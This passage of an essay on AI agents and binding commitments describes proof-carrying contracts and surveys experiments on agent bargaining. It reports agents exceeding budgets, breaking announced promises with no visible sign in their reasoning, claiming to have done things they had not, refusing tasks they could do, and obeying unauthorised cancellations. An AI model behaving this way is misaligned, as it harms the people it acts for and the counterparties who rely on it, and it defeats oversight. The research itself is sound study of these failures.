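The parties could add such a right themselves. The control routine can act on anything it can test in the Airlock's records, so a signed cancellation from the family could be a ground for termination. The parties would have to agree on this before signing and decide what happens to the 300 euros. For instance, they might let the agency keep 100 euros for each night it has booked. They could similarly allow amendments by letting both sides jointly end the contract and sign a new one.

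The agency can stop the agent more easily than it can stop the contract. The guarantees don't depend on which agent sends the requests, so the agency can retrain its agent or switch to a different model without weakening them. If it shuts the agent down and doesn't replace it, the contract runs until day 30 and the family gets its 300 euros back. The agent can also obey the agency completely, because the Airlock will block the booking even if the agency orders the agent to book the hotel that pays commission.

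Stopping can also take time and money, which a contract has to set aside. Ciliberto and colleagues discuss a company that lets an agent run computing jobs within a budget. Suppose the budget is 1,000 euros, and the jobs cost 20 euros a minute and take five minutes to shut down. The control routine must begin the shutdown before the bill passes 900 euros. The agent cannot spend the last 100 euros on new jobs, because its proofs have to account for the cost of the shutdown.

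### What has to be true

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their guarantees hold for every agent, including a malicious one, and provide computer-checkable versions of their proofs. The guarantees depend on seven assumptions, none of them about the agent's intentions. The examples of failure in the table are illustrative.

| What has to be true | How it could fail in the travel contract |
|---|---|
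| The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets through a false proof that a booking is within the budget |
| The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do | The booking tool can add a fee that its description leaves out |
| The control routine starts the contract safely and keeps it within its conditions | It acts too late to begin the refund by day 30 |
| The Airlock runs as agreed | Someone changes the hotel after the Airlock has checked the proof |
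| The records match the world | A hotel confirms a room and then gives it to someone else |
| The conditions and the goal cover what the parties want | The agent books the three nights in three different cities |
| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent also has the password to the family's bank account |

Most of these are ordinary engineering and business risks, and the parties can decide in advance who is responsible for each. Making sure that the contract covers what the parties want is harder, because no proof can show that they have remembered everything. The formal goal in the travel example requires a visa and a hotel for each night, but it doesn't require the hotels to be near one another. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using other AI systems to draft contracts and to search for results that meet every condition but nobody would want. The hotel ratings are also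 vulnerable to manipulation, since a hotel could write its description to get a better rating from the AI model.

The guarantees are also better at preventing bad actions than at ensuring good ones. An agent that can't find a proof in time can't act, even if the action would have been harmless. With a deadline, the Airlock is sure to begin either the payment or the refund in time, but the bank still has to complete it. The paper covers one agent under one contract and does not test how often agents would find the proofs they need, or how much work that would take.

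A commitment that nobody can break is also useful for making threats. The buyer of the warehouse might try to use one to lock in its ruinous lawsuit. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest that certain contracts could require extra approval or disclosure.

### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | What it binds | Who can still stop it | What the counterparty has to trust | How it can fail |
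|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The money in the box | Nobody, unless the conditions allow it | The box and its source of information | Somebody sends it a false report |
| Short transaction | The agent, for a few seconds | The principal, before and after | That the exchange happens completely or not at all | The deal takes longer than the commitment |
| Joint consent | The agent, in matters the agreement covers | All the parties together | The agent and its developer | One party blocks a correction, or all agree to drop a ceiling |
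| Enforcing AI under a court | The AI and whatever it controls | The judges | The judges' independence | One side controls the court, or nobody complains |
| Law-following AI | The agent, where an order is illegal | The principal, by shutdown or retraining | The agent's training, its inspector and the courts | The law allows the principal to break the promise |
| Smart contract | Money and other assets on the blockchain | Nobody, unless the program allows it | The program, its information and whoever orders the transactions | Someone exploits the commitments of others |
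| Proof-carrying contract | Everything the agent does through the Airlock | Nobody, except on the agreed grounds | The seven assumptions | The contract leaves something out, or the records are wrong |

If a deal involves one payment and one simple condition, ordinary escrow offers most of the benefit of a proof-carrying contract, and much less can go wrong. A proof-carrying contract is worth the extra trouble when an agent has to take many steps that nobody can list in advance. The parties can also write the other arrangements into its terms, such as an escrow, a right to cancel or an appeal to a judge. This makes it the best candidate for the warehouse, at least if the seller's agent has to collect documents from several offices before the sale.

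### The warehouse offer in an Airlock

The buyer wants the seller to be able to rely on the offer of 520,000, and wants to keep control of its agent. It can have both by keeping the agent outside the Airlock. The agent negotiates the terms, but the buyer signs them in person, so a hidden instruction in the seller's documents can't commit the buyer to 580,000.

The agent inside the Airlock should be the seller's, because the seller needs to prove that it has met the conditions for payment. If the buyer's agent had to provide that proof, the buyer could shut its agent down, wait for the contract to expire and collect the refund.

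The contract might have these terms:

- The buyer deposits 520,000, and the offer stays open for five days.
- The seller accepts by depositing a signed deed.
- When the seller's agent proves that the land register shows no debts on the building, the Airlock pays the seller and sends the deed to the buyer in a single step.
- Between acceptance and this exchange, the buyer can cancel with a signed message. The seller then receives 50,000, the penalty that covered its loss in the earlier example, and the buyer gets the other 470,000 back.
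- If the seller hasn't accepted after five days, or the exchange hasn't happened 30 days after acceptance, each side gets its deposit back.

| What the buyer wants to do | Can it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down, retrain or replace its agent | Yes | The offer stands |
| Give its agent new orders about other buildings | Yes | The offer stands |
| Withdraw the offer on the second day | No | The seller can still accept |
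| Cancel after the seller has accepted | Yes, until the exchange | The buyer loses 50,000 |
| Lower the price to 505,000 after the seller has accepted | Only if the seller agrees | They replace the contract |
| Take the money back after the exchange | No | The buyer owns the building |
| Pay 550,000 if the seller refuses 520,000 | Yes, from another account | The ceiling fails |

If the buyer finds the overlooked survey a week after the seller accepts, it can cancel for 50,000 instead of losing 70,000 on the building. If it finds the survey after the exchange, it loses the full 70,000. In both cases it can correct or replace the agent that missed the survey.

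The ceiling fails because the Airlock controls only the money that passes through it. To support the ceiling, the buyer could deposit another 90,000, which would go to a charity if the land register showed that the buyer had paid more than 520,000. But the buyer and seller could record a price of 520,000 and have the buyer pay another 30,000 for worthless forklifts. If there is an even chance that someone would notice, the buyer expects to lose 45,000 of its deposit. That is less than the 50,000 it would gain from the purchase, so it would take the deal.

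The deposit would have to be at least 160,000, twice the buyer's gain at 520,000, to rule out every hidden payment of this kind. If the chance of discovery were only one in ten, the deposit would have to be 800,000, more than the building is worth.

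## How do human delegates and AI agents handle commitments in experiments?

A deposit or an Airlock can hold a buyer to a promise no matter what its agent is like. Most negotiations have neither, so the counterparty has to judge how principals and agents behave. Economists have studied this in laboratory experiments with people, and since 2025 researchers have run similar experiments on AI agents.

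### Sending someone else to bargain

People who bargain face to face in experiments are very good at finding deals, yet negotiations outside the laboratory often break down. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000), in *Bargaining Through Agents*, attribute this difference to the agents whom principals usually send to bargain there. In their experiment, they found substantially more inefficiency when agents bargained than when principals did, meaning that the two sides missed more of the gain they could have shared.

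One would expect a higher rate of waste if principals use agents to commit themselves, since incompatible instructions can lose a sale that the principals could have closed in person. But agents can also waste gains because they misunderstand their principals or care less about the result, so the higher rate doesn't by itself show that commitment is the cause.

Commitment without agents can even reduce the number of lost deals. In Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment, one player proposed a division of 12 euros and the other could accept or refuse. In the later rounds, pairs who could not commit beforehand still lost deals, unlike pairs who could, even when only the second player could commit. Most second players in that position demanded about half of the money, although a purely self-interested player would have demanded 10 euros because the proposer received only 2 without a deal. The players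 made these commitments themselves, and both sides could see them and knew that they would hold. A negotiator who faces someone else's agent often cannot see the agent's commitments or know whether they will hold.

The effect of delegation depends a good deal on what the other side can see. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) had people send delegates to play a similar game. Responders who delegated unobserved received less, because proposers thought a delegate would be more willing to accept a tough offer. According to Chlaß and Miettinen, delegates whose incentives the other side could see helped whichever player sent them. A hidden arrangement with an agent may therefore harm the principal, whereas the theory of secret renegotiation predicts only that it has no effect. Proposers also did better through a delegate even though the delegate did not commit them to anything,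 so delegation must have some advantage besides commitment.

### Leaving a way out

In *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility* (Chen, Wang and Zong, 2023), responders chose their own cost of revoking a commitment. Before hearing an offer, each responder named a minimum and the cost they would pay only if they then accepted less.

Suppose a proposer and a responder are dividing 100. The responder names a minimum of 60 and chooses a cost to pay for accepting less. If the cost is 30, the proposer can safely ignore the minimum, because an offer of 35 still leaves the responder with 5, which is better than no deal. If the cost is 60, any offer below the minimum would leave the responder worse off than no deal. Responders pay the cost only if they back down, and proposers conceded more to those who chose a higher one. Yet fewer than 40% of responders chose a cost high enough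 to make their minimum fully credible.

Responders might have been leaving room for a deal in case the proposer could not go that far. Chen and colleagues tested this by telling some responders the least their proposer would accept, and concluded that this explanation was unlikely. Whatever the reason, many principals may keep a power to override that they would do better to give up.

### Changing the contract after the other side has moved

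Landeo and Spier (2012), in *It Takes Three to Tango*, tested what happens when the people who signed a commitment can rewrite it. Yale students played a customer, the customer's existing supplier and a newcomer who could make the same product. The product was worth 1,600 to the customer. It cost the supplier 1,300 to make and the newcomer either 100 or 600.

Suppose the customer agrees to buy from the supplier at 1,300 or pay it a penalty of 1,000 for buying elsewhere. The newcomer can then win the sale only by charging 300 or less, and the penalty transfers most of its profit to the supplier. But if the newcomer asks for 1,100 and the customer and supplier can change their contract, they will cut the penalty to 100. The customer then pays 1,200 instead of 1,300, and the supplier receives 100 instead of selling at cost. A newcomer who expects this has no reason to offer a low price.

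The students behaved broadly as this reasoning predicts. When the contract could be changed, low penalties were more common, and so were high prices from the newcomer. Suppliers also tended to ask for smaller penalties than pure self-interest would suggest. They asked for larger ones when the others could not refuse, so their restraint seems to have come mainly from fear of rejection.

In Landeo and Spier's experiment, the customer and supplier both had to agree to any change, so it did not test a principal who can cancel an agent's instructions without anyone else's agreement.

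### AI agents with a budget

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that, in tests of supply-chain bargaining, AI agents built on language models reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain. They took 2.98 rounds on average, against 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark, and the 95.4% figure doesn't account for any loss from that delay. If each extra round destroyed 5% of the gain, the agents would lose roughly another 8%. Walmart already uses AI agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate minor purchases with thousands of suppliers.

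A principal needs to know what its agent agreed to as well as how often it reached agreement, because an agent that accepts any offer will always reach agreement. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain as buyers and sellers over 50 real products, pairing each model with every other and with itself. Each buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. Buyers were told to refuse any price over budget, and sellers to refuse any price below cost.

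| Model | Went over budget as buyer | Sold below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Buyer agents exceeded their budgets only when the budget was below the retail price, including cases where no acceptable deal existed and the agent should have walked away. These overruns leave the principal with a debt. They also make any ceiling the agent announces less credible, because a seller who knows that this kind of agent sometimes gives way has a reason to keep pushing.

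Some buyers stayed within budget but still made deals that their principals would have refused. With a generous budget, several models paid more than the retail price. This often happened after the seller asked about the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary. The seller then asked for a price close to it. Schelling's buyer gains by revealing a limit because it is low and firm, whereas revealing a high limit only shows the seller how much more to ask for.

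Buyers with low budgets got better prices, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points across budget levels. Part of this difference may arise because a buyer with little money can close a deal only at a low price. But Zhu and colleagues also saw agents with ample budgets accept the first affordable price instead of bargaining.

Some weaker buyers had the opposite problem and kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the 30-round limit ended the talks. A firm position helps only if the other side understands that it is firm, and these buyers seemed not to.

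All nine models are old by the standards of late 2026, so these figures probably overstate how often a current agent would break a plain spending limit. Such limits are also easier to check than a shopper's preferences. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) deals with agents that know the shopper only through a description in words, without numbers. An agent may follow such a description faithfully and still buy something the shopper would have rejected, which a budget check would not catch.

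Pressure from the counterparty is another risk. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested this with 75 conversations in which an agent takes instructions from its principal in one channel while a counterparty probes for information or concessions in another. They also checked whether the agent becomes so guarded that it refuses its principal's reasonable requests. Later researchers cite their work as evidence that agents give in to the counterparty.

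### Promises that pay to break

An agent can stay within its mandate and still break its word to the other side. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had nine frontier models play six standard games in which players publicly announced an action and could then privately take a different one. The models departed from their announcements in about 56.6% of scenarios.

Only some of these departures were selfish. Shi and colleagues sorted them by whether they helped or hurt the model and the group, and the total includes broken promises that left everyone better off. A buyer who announces a ceiling of 520,000 and then pays 550,000 has also departed from its announcement, but to the seller's benefit. The games were played only once, with no court and no reputation to lose, which is the setting where economists least expect players to keep their word. The result is therefore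 a good reason not to rely on an agent's word alone, though it is a poor guide to how the agent would treat a signed contract.

Most of the models broke promises without indicating that they knew it. A principal or counterparty who reads an agent's reasoning for signs of bad faith could therefore miss many broken promises.

### Promises the agent has no means of keeping

An agent may also promise something it cannot do. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that agrees to remind its user tomorrow, although it will not run again until the user writes. The promise is empty as soon as the chatbot makes it, so checking the chatbot's tools is enough to detect the problem.

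Tang and colleagues assembled 293 requests that invite such promises, like requests for a reminder, a callback or a message when a job finishes. Some came from existing collections of voice-assistant commands and customer-support requests, and the rest from templates written for the study. The team tested four fairly small open-weight models on these requests in five setups. One setup had no tools and another had only basic ones, such as a clock. The other three added a scheduler, a memory or a way to pass work to human staff.

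When models had no tools and no information about what the system could do between messages, 45.9% of responses failed. In 37.2% the model made an empty promise, and in 8.7% it claimed to have done something it had not. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4%, mostly because it told users it couldn't do what they wanted. It also graded every reply, including its own.

The 45.9% failure rate depends partly on the choice of requests. Just over half came from templates, and these failed more often than requests taken from real voice-assistant commands, which failed about a quarter of the time. The automatic grader was also stricter than the human annotators. If every reply on which they disagreed counted in the models' favour, the failure rate would still be 31.5%.

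Tang and colleagues tried three fixes on the open-weight models.

| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Rise in needless refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% | |
| Tell the model what it can do between messages | 25% | 15% | 2 points |
| Order it to use the right tool or decline | 5% | 10% | 9 points |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | 3% | 2% | 1 point |

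Giving models only the facts helped only when they had no way to act. Telling them to use a tool or decline made them turn down reminders they could have set. Rewriting worked best, but it only replaces the false promise of a reminder with a statement that there won't be one.

These were promises to the agent's own user, and Tang and colleagues excluded anything the agent wrote on the user's behalf. If a buyer's assistant drafts an email telling the seller that the deposit will arrive tomorrow, they would not count it, even if the assistant has no access to the buyer's bank. The closest they came to testing promises to a counterparty was in runs where the model worked for a fictional utility company and the user was the company's customer. Models with basic tools failed in 18.3% of responses in that role, compared with 32.8% as a general assistant. A company could still be held responsible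 for the remaining failures, as Air Canada was for its chatbot.

### When somebody cancels the promise

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, come closest to testing an override of a promise the agent has already made. In their experiment, an AI assistant in a company's group chat promises an employee that it will do something once a condition is met, such as book a room when the agenda is final. Someone then cancels the request, and the condition is met some messages later. Wei and colleagues varied who cancelled and how, and scored six models on 1,080 episodes.

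Their rule is close to the one Owens and Hobbes give for promises. Alice can release the assistant, and so can anyone she names or the company's policy authorises, but rank alone does not give someone that power.

Without a stated policy, the larger models dropped the promise for almost anyone who told them to. When a colleague of equal rank cancelled directly, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. When Alice's manager cancelled, Qwen dropped it in 97% of runs and GPT in 100%. Both models usually dropped the promise without asking Alice. Obedience does not explain every dropped promise, however. When nobody had cancelled, Qwen still failed to act in 31% of runs and GPT in 17%, partly because one kind of request left out necessary information.

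The manager in this experiment most closely resembles a principal who changes its mind. Someone who cares most about corrigibility might be pleased that the models stopped, but Alice would not. Wei and colleagues accept that the manager's case has no single right answer when the company has said nothing, and they left it out of the accuracy scores.

A one-paragraph policy changed the larger models' behavior. Under it, only the requester or someone they named could cancel a request, managers had no such power by default, and the assistant should check any other cancellation with the requester. GPT-6.1 Sol then consulted the requester in 98% of the cases where the cancellation came from someone without authority. It was following the company's standing rule over one manager's instruction, so it was not defying its principal. This resembles Schelling's board of directors, whose agent is firm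 because nobody can change the instructions in time. But the company can rewrite its policy whenever it likes, and Alice would then lose her protection.

The smaller models had a different fault. Qwen3.5-9B still carried out the promise in 69% of the runs in which Alice herself had cancelled it. It typically replied that it understood, then booked the room a few messages later. The policy did not fix this, and it made another model, GPT-6 Luna, more likely to carry out cancelled promises. A buyer would have the same problem if its agent acknowledged an order not to send an offer and then sent it.

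After Alice cancelled a promise, a colleague could also often revive it by telling the assistant to go ahead after all. Five of the six models obeyed the colleague in at least two thirds of runs without a policy, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8%. Wei et al. tested only instructions from fellow employees, but a seller might try the same thing on an agent whose buyer had just withdrawn an offer.

Wei and colleagues then had five of the models keep a written record of each promise, including whom they owed it to and whether it still stood. Qwen3.5-9B carried out 6% of cancelled promises with the record, down from 67%. But using the record alone also led the models to write down cancellations by people who had no right to cancel, in 42% to 85% of such cases depending on the model. Combining the record with the policy worked better. GPT-6 Luna handled 83% of episodes correctly with both, compared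 with 49% with the policy alone.

### The missing experiment

Alice's replies in these episodes were scripted, so the results cannot show whether a real person in Alice's position would trust the assistant again. She was also a colleague, not an outside party with a claim against the company. No published experiment seems to cover the whole sequence, in which a principal overrules a promise its agent made to an outsider, the agent responds, and the outsider decides how far to rely on the agent's next promise.

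A test could use the warehouse. AI agents would negotiate for buyers, and human volunteers would play sellers and earn more for better deals. Each agent would make a final offer of 520,000. The sellers would learn one of four things about the buyer's power to override the agent:

- The buyer has no such power.
- Using it costs the buyer 90,000, which is more than the buyer's whole gain.
- Using it costs nothing.
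- The seller is not told.

The first measure is whether the seller accepts or holds out for more. If Schelling is right, sellers should hold out most often when an override is free. The comparison has to include rounds in which no buyer uses the override, because its existence alone may change what sellers do. Detecting a fall in acceptances from 60% to 50% would take about 400 sellers in each group.

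The promise to pay needs a separate measure. After accepting, the seller could spend money on moving out early, which would be worth 20,000 if the sale went through and nothing otherwise. Spending 4,000 on this makes sense if the seller thinks the sale has at least a 20% chance of going through, while spending 16,000 requires a chance of at least 80%. The amount sellers will spend therefore shows how far they rely on the promise, provided that they are not especially afraid of losses and cannot recover the money from the buyer.

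In some rounds the buyer would order the agent to withdraw before it sent the offer, between the offer and the seller's acceptance, or after the acceptance. Researchers would record whether the agent obeyed, whether it told the seller promptly and truthfully, and whether it tried to talk the buyer out of withdrawing. They would also need rounds with no such order, as in Wei and colleagues' study, to distinguish obedience from forgetting. The buyer's reason for withdrawing would be a real mistake, such as the overlooked survey, in half of the withdrawals and only a cheaper building in the other half.

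The same sellers should then play more rounds. Jensen's result about central banks depends on how long people stay suspicious after a broken promise, and later rounds would measure this directly. They would also test Wei Dai's objection if sellers saw, before each round, how often this buyer had kept its promises and how reliably this agent had carried out the buyer's orders. If overrides are free and sellers respond only to the buyer's record, they trust the agent no more than they trust the buyer. If a reliable agent makes them spend more on moving out even when the buyer's record stays the same, Dai's conclusion is too strong for ordinary promises.
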